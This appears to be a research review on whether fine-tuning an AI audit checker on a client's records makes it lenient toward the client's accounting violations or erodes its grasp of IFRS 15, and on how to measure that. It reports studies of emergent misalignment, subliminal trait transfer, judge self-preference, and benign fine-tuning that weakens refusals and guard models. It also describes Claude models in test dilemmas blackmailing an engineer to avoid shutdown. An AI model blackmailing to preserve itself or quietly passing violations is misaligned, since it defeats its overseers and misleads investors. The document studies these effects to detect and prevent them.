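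A better comparison would train the same model on two bodies of text that differ mainly in outlook. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) does this by adapting the same Qwen3 models to 52,304 political articles from Wikipedia and, separately, to the matching articles from Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. An audit firm could likewise train one copy of a model on the retailer's files and another on those of a similar company that books its revenue on time. If only the first copy became more lenient towards early sales, training on retail paperwork in general could not be the cause.

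### Emergent misalignment

Experiments on emergent misalignment give some reason to think that a checker taught by the retailer's notes to pass early sales might also become less strict about other things. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o and other models on conversations in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. Some of the models then gave harmful advice or expressed hostile opinions about people when asked questions unrelated to code. This effect largely disappeared when the users in the training conversations had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

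Review notes that approve violations without mentioning them resemble the undisclosed security holes. A note such as "booked on order, which departs from IFRS 15, but immaterial this year" is more like the security class, because it gives the reviewer's reason for letting the entry through. This suggests that candid notes may be safer training data than bare approvals, though nobody seems to have tested this on such notes.

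According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), other teams have produced emergent misalignment in many models and with several training methods, including LoRA adapters of rank 1, the lowest possible. An audit firm's client adapters would have at least that rank. But researchers still disagree about why emergent misalignment happens. Measurements of it are also unreliable, because the same outputs can get quite different scores depending on the judge model or threshold, and the usual score doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

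This kind of misalignment is also less common than the early reports implied. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models were more susceptible (the correlation with size was 0.67). Models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases while keeping over 90% of the performance on the task. This is encouraging for a firm that fine-tunes a small model and watches it closely. Stopping early offers no protection against leniency on early sales, though, if passing early sales is part of the task the model learns first.

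Some of the effect may come from superficial features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a handful of good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but most of this apparent recovery turned out to depend on response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

The spread is also uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on questions before training to partly predict which ones it would answer badly afterward. Where leniency spreads may therefore depend on how the checker grouped transactions before fine-tuning. For instance, if the model represents early sales and sales with a secret right of return similarly, leniency might spread from the first to the second even though the retailer's notes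 mention only the first.

### Subliminal learning

Training data can also carry a trait that no reader would find in it. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a "teacher" model a preference, such as a fondness for one animal, and had it generate number sequences. A "student" model fine-tuned on those sequences picked up the same preference, but only when it came from the same base model as the teacher.

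The second finding rules out most of what an auditor might fear. The retailer's staff are not copies of the checker, so the numbers they type into a ledger shouldn't pass on their attitudes in this way. The risk would come from synthetic data, such as practice examples that the firm's previous adapted checker wrote for its successor. If the previous checker had absorbed the retailer's norms, the new one might inherit some of its leniency, even after someone had removed every early sale from the examples.

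*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the original findings and extended them to new preferences and to chess moves. But the strength of the effect varied with the trait and the task, and one model showed almost none.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that subliminal learning disappeared when researchers trained all of a model's weights. With LoRA, it was strongest at intermediate ranks. A student trained with a standard opening instruction also didn't show the trait when that instruction was missing. These limits make subliminal learning an unreliable way to transmit anything for most purposes. But an audit firm would probably use LoRA and the same standard instruction every time, so the effect could still occur there.

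### Preference leakage

An LLM judge can also favour text because of where it came from. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller student model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another.

The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives that student 40%, GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average of 50%. The score averages this excess over the two students in a pair. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6% with one type of student and 27.9% with another. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was −0.1% and 1.7%, so not every pair of judges shows the bias.

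Much of the bias seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style while keeping the content, the bias score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably pick out their students' answers when asked, so the bias did not come from recognising them. The bias was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger on programming and writing.

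These experiments did not retrain the judges, so they are indirect evidence about an adapted checker. Li and colleagues' definition of relatedness does include a judge fine-tuned on the output of the model it judges. The checker would fit that definition if the retailer drafted its memos with a language model and the audit firm trained the checker on them. But the experiments on inheritance tested the reverse case, in which the data generator descended from the judge. Those scores were 19.3% and 22.3%, nearly as high as when the generator and judge were the same model.

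Research cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) links judges' preference for their own text to how predictable that text is to them, which suggests how training could produce a similar bias. Fine-tuning on the retailer's memos makes the retailer's style more predictable to the checker, which might then rate a new memo in that style too favourably. If so, the bias would mainly affect judgements of written explanations and hardly affect those of ledger entries, which have little style.

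### Whether reasons spread further than verdicts

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on which kinds of text change a model's behaviour broadly. The researchers tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained the models on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the conversations also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

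The researchers then trained a model on conversations in which the user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The model matched their best results from training on data that resembled the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and did better on a separate, broader assessment. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents and stories weren't about blackmail scenarios.

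If client data works in the same way, the retailer's memos could do more damage than its review notes. A note that ends "no exception" shows a decision without the reasoning behind it, but a model might apply a memo's argument for booking revenue early to subscriptions, deposits and gift cards.

Ordinary memos would probably not be so effective. Anthropic designed its texts for this purpose, generated them in bulk and tried many versions. Most of the improvement came from one editing step, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The texts also encouraged behaviour that Anthropic's other training already favoured. A memo defending early booking, however, contradicts the accounting textbooks and standards presumably in the base checker's training data, and nobody has shown how much repetition it would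 take to outweigh them.

Writing for another Anthropic team seven months later, Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*) is more pessimistic about alignment training in general. Lindsey says that it often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with what Kutasov and colleagues found. Their obvious first attempt, training on near-copies of the test, improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Broad generalisation seems possible with carefully chosen text, but it doesn't usually happen.

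Poor generalisation would make leniency about early sales less likely to spread to bribery or fictitious suppliers. But next year's early sales will look almost exactly like the ones in the training notes, so a model wouldn't need to generalise far to pass them.

### Knowing a norm and endorsing it

A model might learn what the client does without coming to treat it as correct. A new accountant at the retailer, for example, soon learns that her colleagues book revenue when an order arrives. She can predict what they will do with the next order and still think it wrong. Much of the evidence on prose fits both a model that has only learned the client's practice and one that has also come to treat it as correct.

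Some researchers want a model only to describe people's opinions. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) trains models to predict how different groups will answer survey questions. A model that did this perfectly would not hold any single group's opinions, since it would have to predict all of them. A checker trained in a similar way would learn to predict what this retailer's reviewers would conclude, which is useful for an auditor to know.

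An evaluator could tell the two apart by asking the adapted checker several questions about the same early sale.

| Question or task | Checker that only knows the norm | Checker that has absorbed it |
|---|---|---|
| Would the retailer's reviewers pass this sale? | Yes | Yes |
| Does this sale comply with IFRS 15? | No | Yes |
| Review this entry as usual | Flags it | Passes it |

A test that only asks the model to predict what the client would say provides no evidence that the model has taken over the client's tolerances, because a model could predict them without adopting them. CommunityLM's prompts have this limitation.

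The wording of a question can change a model's answers. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared questions about how people would and should respond to someone who breaks a social norm. People favoured restraint under both wordings. The models expected too much intervention, and when asked what people should do, they endorsed more confrontational responses. Kutasov and colleagues found a related gap after training models on documents about Claude. The models answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think", and the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, a model in public use.

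However, across the experimental versions of those models, the ones that remembered more of the constitution's content also tended to blackmail less. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had partly internalised the text. But the versions also differed in how much text they had trained on, and more training could have improved memory and behaviour separately.

The answers to the second and third questions may also conflict. A checker might correctly explain that IFRS 15 requires control to pass before revenue is booked, then write "no exception" on the next sale booked early because the entry has the same format as thousands of training notes that ended that way. It would be hard to say whether such a model endorses early booking. This makes no difference to an investor, because the checker approves the sale either way. An auditor who had tested only the checker's knowledge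 of the standard would not discover the error.

Tests could also miss the problem if only certain cues trigger it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites research by Dubiński and colleagues on three methods that developers use to reduce emergent misalignment. All three reduced it, but some misalignment remained and appeared only in response to particular cues, including harmless ones. The retailer's name or its account codes could be such a cue. The checker would then apply IFRS 15 properly to an invented company in a test but too leniently to the retailer.

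How the training text presents a verdict probably affects what the model learns from it. If each "no exception" came with the reviewer, date and reason, the model could at least learn who passed the sale and why, and treat whether the sale met the standard as a separate question. A checker that kept the two separate would be more useful than one that had never seen the retailer's files, because it could point the auditor to entries that the retailer's reviewers routinely pass but IFRS 15 does not allow.

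## Can harmless client data weaken a checker's grasp of the outside standard?

A checker may get worse at finding violations even if it trains on the records of a client that has none. Suppose the audit firm has a second client, a retailer that books every sale on time, and fine-tunes a copy of the checker on its files. The checker would learn no leniency from those files, but training on them could still make it forget some of what it knew about IFRS 15. Most of the evidence on this kind of forgetting comes from chat models, which often refuse fewer harmful requests after training on harmless text.

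### How new training damages an old ability

Fine-tuning lowers the loss on the new examples and ignores everything else. After a small training step of size η, the loss on the old task changes by roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

Each ∇L is a gradient, the direction of weight change that raises that loss fastest. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the retailer's files also improves the checker at its earlier work, but if they point in opposite directions, each step that improves it on those files makes it worse at that work. The training software never computes the old loss, so the trainer gets no warning of the decline.

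Every entry in the second retailer's files has the same answer, so training could lower the loss either by teaching the checker about the retailer or by just raising the score of "no exception" for every entry. Suppose the base checker gives "no exception" a probability of 90% on a proper sale and 10% on an early one. If training adds 3 to the log-odds for every entry, those probabilities become 99.5% and 69%. The loss on a proper sale falls from 0.105 to 0.006, but the checker now passes early sales. The gap between the two kinds of sale is still 4.4 in log-odds, so a stricter cut-off would separate them, whereas no cut-off could if training had closed the gap.

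Much apparent forgetting seems to be recoverable. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on invented biographies, taught it to answer questions about them, and then taught it about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. But when they briefly retrained it on half of the old questions, it answered nearly all of the other half correctly, and still got 96% right at the end of the new training. A model that had lost those facts would have scored close to zero. In a separate test, training Llama 2 on ten examples that gave it an obedient new identity cut its refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten examples of refusals brought the rate back to about 99%.

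Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They also used invented biographies, and found that if the new answers all came from one part of the vocabulary, the model's recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered while it trained on new facts alone, and then slowly declined. Recall collapsed because all the model's internal representations shifted in the same direction, towards the new answers, which hid the old facts without erasing them. The slow decline came from small changes specific to each fact, which accumulated and did not reverse.

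Adding 3 to every entry's log-odds is a shift of this common kind, but the recovery may not carry over. In Palit and colleagues' simplified model, the shift shrinks because it starts to interfere with telling the new facts apart. If every entry ends in "no exception", the checker never has to tell entries apart, so nothing would shrink it. This extrapolates from experiments on factual recall, and a checker might behave differently.

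### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues first drew wide attention to the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned two chat models for one pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows how often replies got the worst grade.

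| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened the safeguards more. Fraud and economic harm were among the topics where the safeguards weakened most consistently. This is worrying for an auditor, although helping someone commit fraud is a different failure from not noticing it.

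How much harmless data weakens a model's safeguards depends heavily on the kind of data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Training on Alpaca raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 LoRA runs on their seven main models. Maths problems and medical exam questions usually changed it by only a few points, although the maths problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model. Ledger entries with short verdicts resemble exam questions more than they resemble Alpaca, which is mildly reassuring. But short answers don't guarantee that safeguards will hold, since *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that they weakened in Llama 2 and Mistral after training on maths, code and sentiment classification.

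Fine-tuning data may be riskier when they resemble the examples from which a model learned its safeguards. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) safety-trained copies of Llama 2 on examples chosen to be more or less similar to the later fine-tuning data. After training on Alpaca, the copy with 5,000 similar safety examples scored 44.7% for harmfulness, against 39.7% for the copy with dissimilar ones. The largest gap was about ten points. With only 1,000 safety examples, however, a random selection did worst. A retailer's ledger presumably resembles the accounting examples used to train the base checker, so an audit firm may be in the riskier position. Ledger entries are also very uniform, and Hsiung and colleagues found that 100 Alpaca questions in the same list format did more damage than 100 chosen for resembling harmful data.

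Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether fine-tuning makes a model more harmful because of the data's content or because of the training itself. They trained a small Llama model on the Alpaca and Dolly questions, but with answers the model had written itself. It became much less harmful than copies trained on the original answers, which suggests that unfamiliar text causes most of the harm. Review notes in one audit team's shorthand would be unfamiliar to most base checkers.

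They also found that two training runs differing only in their random seed produced models that fulfilled 73% and 82% of unsafe requests. An audit firm that trains one adapter per client and tests it once could therefore easily mistake a lucky run for a safe method.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that training a model to answer harmless requests it had at first refused can also make it more likely to comply with harmful ones. This is perhaps the closest parallel to adapting a checker, because an audit firm does something similar when it trains a checker on dismissed alerts. Suppose the base checker flagged a supplier rebate, and the alert was correctly dismissed with the note "no exception". The firm wants the checker to learn about rebates from this example, but the checker may instead learn to flag less in general and so miss violations, even though the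 notes were correct and the entries harmless.

### An experiment on three guard models

Guard models, which classify text as allowed or forbidden, are closer to checkers than chat models are. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three of them: IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 2B, Meta's LlamaGuard-3 8B and WildGuard, an open guard built on Mistral 7B. They trained each for three passes through 2,000 Alpaca examples, using LoRA adapters. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and used keywords to classify its outputs as refusals, compliance or "ambiguous" (neither).

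They also looked inside the guards. For each prompt, they recorded the activations (the internal numbers a layer computes) at the last word fragment of the prompt. A standard matrix decomposition then gave them the 32 directions that best captured how harmful and harmless prompts differ and vary. They call the space these directions span the safety subspace. "Safety drift" is how far fine-tuning moves the activations within that subspace. Two other measures concern the arrangement of the prompts instead of the distance they have moved. The Fisher score is

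$$FS=\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}\rVert}{\sigma_{\text{harmful}}+\sigma_{\text{harmless}}}$$

where μ is a group's average activation and σ its spread, so a higher score means that the two groups lie further apart for their size. CKA, or centred kernel alignment, compares which prompts lie close to which before and after training. It is 1 if the pattern is unchanged and 0 if nothing of it remains.

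The table compares three versions of each guard: the original, one after ordinary fine-tuning, and one that trained with a protective penalty.

| Guard and version | Refusals | Ambiguous outputs | Fisher score | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, original | 85% | 15% | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Granite Guardian, fine-tuned | 0% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Granite Guardian, with penalty | 75% | 20% | 0.55 | 0.98 |
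| LlamaGuard-3, original | 5% | 90% | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| LlamaGuard-3, fine-tuned | 15% | 75% | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| LlamaGuard-3, with penalty | 25% | 65% | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard, original | 35% | 65% | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| WildGuard, fine-tuned | 5% | 90% | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard, with penalty | 20% | 80% | 1.08 | 0.86 |

Hossain and colleagues also tested WildGuard on four larger sets of harmful prompts, using LlamaGuard-3 to judge whether each attack succeeded. Fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 9.2% to 17.1%, with increases on all four sets.

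The refusal figures are weak evidence, despite Granite Guardian's striking fall from 85% to 0%. The test used only 20 prompts, so LlamaGuard's apparent improvement from 5% to 15% is a difference of two prompts. Its starting rate is also odd, since a purpose-built guard should refuse more than one harmful prompt in 20 before fine-tuning. LlamaGuard normally outputs a label, "safe" or "unsafe", so the keyword search may well have counted correct labels as ambiguous. If so, the refusal rate mostly measured how the guards phrased their outputs.

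The training data raise a similar problem. Alpaca teaches a model to write helpful answers to general instructions rather than classify them, and a guard that starts writing answers instead of labels has stopped working. An audit firm, however, would train its checker on entries and verdicts, which keep the old output format. Hossain and colleagues used neither client records nor classification examples, so they tested a harsher change of task than a checker would normally undergo.

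There is also some reason to doubt Granite Guardian's zeros. A distance of 0.00 between harmful and harmless prompts means that the guard's internal states for the two groups no longer differed on average. Hossain and colleagues conclude that training destroyed the boundary between the groups, but a numerical breakdown during training could produce the same zeros. It would be good to repeat the run, especially since Fraser and colleagues' results varied so much with the seed.

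Hossain and colleagues suggest that the collapse happened because guards' safety knowledge is concentrated in a few directions, which makes them efficient but brittle. In support, they compare Granite Guardian's 85-point fall with a drop of about 55 points that they attribute to Qi and colleagues' chat models. But Qi and colleagues' own figures for Alpaca are increases of 26 and 16 points on a different measure, so the comparison is poor evidence that guards are more fragile. The claim that CKA and the Fisher score predict behaviour also looks weak for models other than Granite Guardian. LlamaGuard and WildGuard both ended at a CKA of 0.83, but refusals rose in one and fell sharply in the other.

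### The penalty on safety-related directions

The protective penalty, which Hossain and colleagues call Fisher-weighted safety subspace regularisation, adds a second term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\big\lVert \hat F_\ell\odot U_\ell^{\top}\big(h_\ell(x;\theta)-h_\ell(x;\theta_0)\big)\big\rVert^2$$

Here *h* is the activation for a safety prompt *x* at layer ℓ, computed with either the current weights θ or the original weights θ₀. *U* keeps only the part of the change in the safety subspace, so the guard can change freely outside it. *F̂* gives more weight to the directions in which the activations are strongest. Every 20 steps, the software compares the gradients of the task and the penalty, and raises λ if they conflict.

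With the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the prompts, and attacks on WildGuard succeeded only 3.6% of the time, less often than before any fine-tuning. But the penalty protects only what the safety prompts cover. In one of 22 categories, physical harm, the success rate of attacks on WildGuard rose from 0% to 10%, which Hossain and colleagues blame on the small number of such prompts in their set. An audit firm using this method would need examples of every kind of violation it wanted the checker to keep detecting.

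A simpler remedy is to mix some examples of the old behavior into the new data. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, chose safety examples for their variety and for how the model should respond to them. They cut harmful outputs by up to 41% with only 0.05% more training data. That fits Zheng and colleagues' result with ten examples. If the model still has the old ability, a small number of examples may be enough.

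### Does the model stop recognising harm?

A chat model might answer a harmful request because it no longer detects the harm, or because it detects the harm and answers anyway. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these apart in Llama 3 8B. They found one direction in its activations that separates harmful from harmless requests and another that separates compliant answers from refusals. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the activations for harmful requests had moved far towards compliance but hardly at all along the harmfulness direction, and harmful and harmless requests still formed clearly separate clusters. This suggests that the model had become more compliant but still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. However, the analysis rests mainly on one model and on judging the clusters by eye.

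Cao and colleagues tested the same idea much more broadly. They fitted a probe to each original model, which is a simple formula that uses the model's activations to score how harmful a request looks. They then applied each probe unchanged to all of that model's fine-tuned versions, both at the end of the user's request and at the last piece of fixed formatting text before the answer starts. The table shows how much of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests the probes still detected.

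| Fine-tuned models | End of the request | Just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals held | 101% | 87% |
| Refusals weakened | 103% | 38% |

At the end of the request, the distinction between harmful and harmless requests was intact even in a model that went on to comply with 92% of harmful ones. Just before the answer, however, harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side. In the models with weakened refusals, the probe with its original cut-off missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at that point, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. It still ranked nearly all harmful requests above harmless ones, so a new cut-off would have worked. But some separation had been lost, since even a newly fitted probe recovered only 67% of the original separation just before the answer.

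This is strong evidence against simple forgetting in chat models, with two reservations. First, a probe can detect information in the activations that the model may not be using. Second, the test was fairly easy because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. When Cao and colleagues used harmless requests written to look harmful, the probe was noticeably less accurate, even on the original models.

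The results for two of the three guards fit this explanation better than they fit a collapse. WildGuard's Fisher score rose slightly while its refusals fell, and Hossain and colleagues attribute its decline to a disrupted decision step. LlamaGuard kept about three-quarters of its Fisher score. Only Granite Guardian appears to have lost the distinction altogether, and that result most needs repeating.

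### When the answer is the classification

A chat model that recognises a harmful request still has to decide whether to help, but a checker makes no such separate decision because its only job is to give a verdict. If it internally represents an early sale as different from a proper one but writes "no exception" for both, the auditor still misses the violation.

The repair depends on which result carries over. If it is Zhang and colleagues' finding, the adapted checker has kept its knowledge and only how readily it flags has changed, so the firm could fix it by moving the cut-off or adding a few reminders. If it is Granite Guardian's collapse, neither would work, and the firm would have to go back to the base checker. In both cases the cause would differ from learned leniency, because the client's files need not contain any wrong decisions.

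It is harder to say whether a checker would still be able to tell a sale booked too early from one booked properly, since none of these experiments tested so fine a distinction. Requests for help with a bank robbery share little vocabulary with requests for a recipe, but an early sale and a proper one may differ only in a dispatch date and a clause about who bears the risk of loss. A model can probably lose the ability to make that distinction well before it stops recognising requests for help with a bank robbery.

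The closest experiment on financial records used an anomaly detector, in which forgetting works differently. Hemati, Schreyer and Borth (2021), in *Continual Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Continuous Auditing*, trained an autoencoder on ten successive batches of city payments, in which one department gradually shut down. As the department's payments became rarer, the detector forgot them. By the end, in the Philadelphia data, it reconstructed them less accurately than any other department's, so an auditor would have received false alarms about legitimate payments. Ten planted payments with unusual combinations of values still stood out, with an average reconstruction error of 34.1 against 3.9 for the department's payments. In the Chicago data, however, planted payments with rare individual values scored 3.9 against the department's 3.0, close enough for a busy reviewer to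 miss them among the false alarms.

Replaying 500 stored payments from earlier batches solved most of this problem in Philadelphia, reducing the department's error to 2.2, compared with 2.0 from training on all the batches together. So an anomaly detector flags too much when it forgets what normal data looks like. A checker that learns verdicts could flag too much or too little.

Research on LLM judges suggests that fine-tuning narrows their competence. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) concluded that a judge fine-tuned on a single task loses its generality and becomes a classifier for that task. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that nearly all the judges tested did worse on questions missing from their training than on new answers to familiar questions. This doesn't show that the judges forgot anything, because the untrained model might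 also have found the unfamiliar questions harder. But it does suggest that an adapted checker would be weakest on cases its training didn't cover. If the second retailer starts selling subscriptions, its old files won't have prepared the checker for them, and the training may have weakened whatever the base checker knew about them.

### Domain data that improve a guard

Specialised training can also improve a guard. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, trained one for finance, medicine and law, where general guards often miss harm that technical language conceals. One of their examples is a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so obscuring it would mislead investors.

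On a test set of 2,275 specialised items, ExpGuard reached an F1 score of 93.3% for prompts and 92.7% for responses, against 84.4% and 77.4% for WildGuard. The two performed similarly on public tests of general safety, where ExpGuard scored 85.7% for prompts and 78.5% for responses, and WildGuard scored 84.2% and 78.8%.

The data mixture seems to explain this. Only about 20,000 of the 57,000 training examples were specialised, and the rest were general. When Choi and colleagues left out the human-written general examples, the score for prompts on the public tests fell from 85.7% to 81.3%, while the score on the specialised test stayed at about 93%. An audit firm that tested its checker only on the client's kind of transaction would have missed the loss.

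The labels were also independent of any organisation under review. At least two of three language models from different developers had to agree on each example's category, and people with banking experience checked the financial part of the test set. A retailer's review notes lack these safeguards. ExpGuard is also only partial evidence about adaptation, because Choi and colleagues compared it with other guards rather than with an earlier version of itself, and because it screens for harmful requests and replies rather than accounting violations.

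Guard models can learn a new standard quickly. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's first guard model on a dataset whose categories differed from the guard's own. With a fifth of the data, it did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it. This helps if the new labels follow IFRS 15, but a guard might learn a client's own standard just as quickly.

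## How could an adapted checker's independence be measured?

An audit firm can give the base checker and the adapted checker the same cases, including some with violations that experts outside the client have confirmed, and count how many each flags. The firm also needs matched cases from a company whose data the checker never trained on, because fine-tuning may have made the checker worse on all companies' cases. The retailer's figures in this section are hypothetical.

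### Building the test

Since the right answers can't come from the retailer's own review notes, the firm could draw entries at random and have experts read the contracts behind them, but that takes a lot of reading. Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli (2024), in *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, give the usual formula from medical testing. To estimate a detection rate *p* to within a margin *E*, when a share *P* of the items are violations, an evaluator needs

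$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2P}$$

With a detection rate near 80%, a margin of five points and violations in 3% of entries, that comes to about 8,200 entries, of which only 246 or so are violations. Seeded violations, which someone places in the test material on purpose, avoid most of this work. The firm could proceed as follows:

1. Set aside a period that the checker won't train on, such as the latest year.
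2. Take real sales from that period and write versions that breach IFRS 15, each with a matching contract, invoice and delivery record.
3. Write an acceptable twin for each violation, which differs only in the deciding fact, such as whether the customer controlled the goods on the booking date.
4. Have at least two accountants with no ties to the retailer or the audit team judge every case from the contracts, without seeing the old review notes or any checker's verdict.
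5. Rewrite every case as an entry at another company, changing the names, products and account codes but not the facts that matter under IFRS 15.
6. Run both checkers on all the cases with the same prompt and settings.

The twins are meant to catch a checker that has stopped looking at the deciding fact. A checker that passes all the retailer's pre-order business will pass both twins, while one that has learned how the retailer's contracts work will pass only the acceptable one. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, used the same idea to test when language models judge an action to be warranted. They asked whether it would be wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one, then asked the same about an industrial dehumidifier. The model needs the same knowledge for all four questions, and for a given tool only the state of the room changes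 the answer.

The prompt has to stay the same because prompts can have a similar effect to training. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that a model's system prompt affects how readily it refuses requests more than how well it tells unsafe requests from safe ones.

Recording why the checker flagged a case also helps. A checker that flags an early sale because the amount is a round number is right only by luck, and it may miss the next early sale if the amount isn't round. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review recommendations that either met a user's requirements or broke exactly one of them. When the models rejected a bad recommendation, they named the broken requirement 98% of the time.

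Suppose the base checker flags 80% of the early sales at both companies. The adapted checker flags 60% of the retailer's and 78% of the other company's. The loss specific to the client is then

$$(80-60)-(80-78)=18\text{ points}$$

The base checker's equal scores matter because they suggest that the two sets of cases are about equally hard. Suppose instead that the other company's cases were easier and the base checker caught 95% of them. On the usual bell-curve model of evidence, a general decline that lowered this figure to 90% would lower the retailer's figure from 80% to about 68%. Subtracting one drop from the other would then show a client-specific loss of seven points where there was none.

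### Controls for other causes

An 18-point loss could still have a cause other than the retailer's violations. Three more comparisons help narrow down the cause: testing a checker adapted to a third company, testing one adapted to the retailer's data with the violations removed, and presenting the retailer's cases under another company's name.

| Version of the checker | Early sales flagged, retailer's cases | Early sales flagged, matched cases |
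|---|---|---|
| Base checker | 80% | 80% |
| Adapted to the retailer | 60% | 78% |
| Adapted to a third company that books sales on time | 78% | 78% |
| Adapted to the retailer's data without the early sales | 76% | 78% |
| Adapted to the retailer, with another company's name on each case | 70% | – |

With these results, fine-tuning on any company's records would account for about two points of the 20-point fall. Removing the early sales from the training data recovers 16 points, so those entries and their approvals caused most of the fall. Changing only the retailer's name recovers ten points, so half of the fall depends on the checker recognising that name. Most of the rest presumably depends on other cues, such as the retailer's account codes or the wording of its contracts.

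Removing the violations is the most informative control but also the most laborious, because someone has to find them first. The firm should replace them with the same number of acceptable entries so that both versions train on the same amount of data. It should also train each version several times, because the random seed alone can change results by several points, as Fraser and colleagues' two runs showed.

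### Sensitivity and criterion

A checker can miss more violations because it has become worse at telling them from acceptable entries, or because it now wants more evidence before it flags anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. It assumes that each case gives the checker some amount of evidence of a violation, that this evidence follows one bell curve for violations and another for acceptable entries, and that the checker flags a case when the evidence passes a threshold. If *H* is the detection rate, *F* the false-alarm rate and *z* the inverse of the normal distribution function, then

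$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two curves in units of their spread. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, so a checker with a higher criterion flags less readily.

| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
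| Adapted, flags less readily | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 |
| Adapted, discriminates less well | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |

Both adapted checkers miss 40% of the violations. The one in the second row still separates violations from acceptable entries as well as the base checker did, and a lower threshold would bring its detection rate back to about 80%. With the checker in the third row, the firm could get back to 80% only by accepting more false alarms than before.

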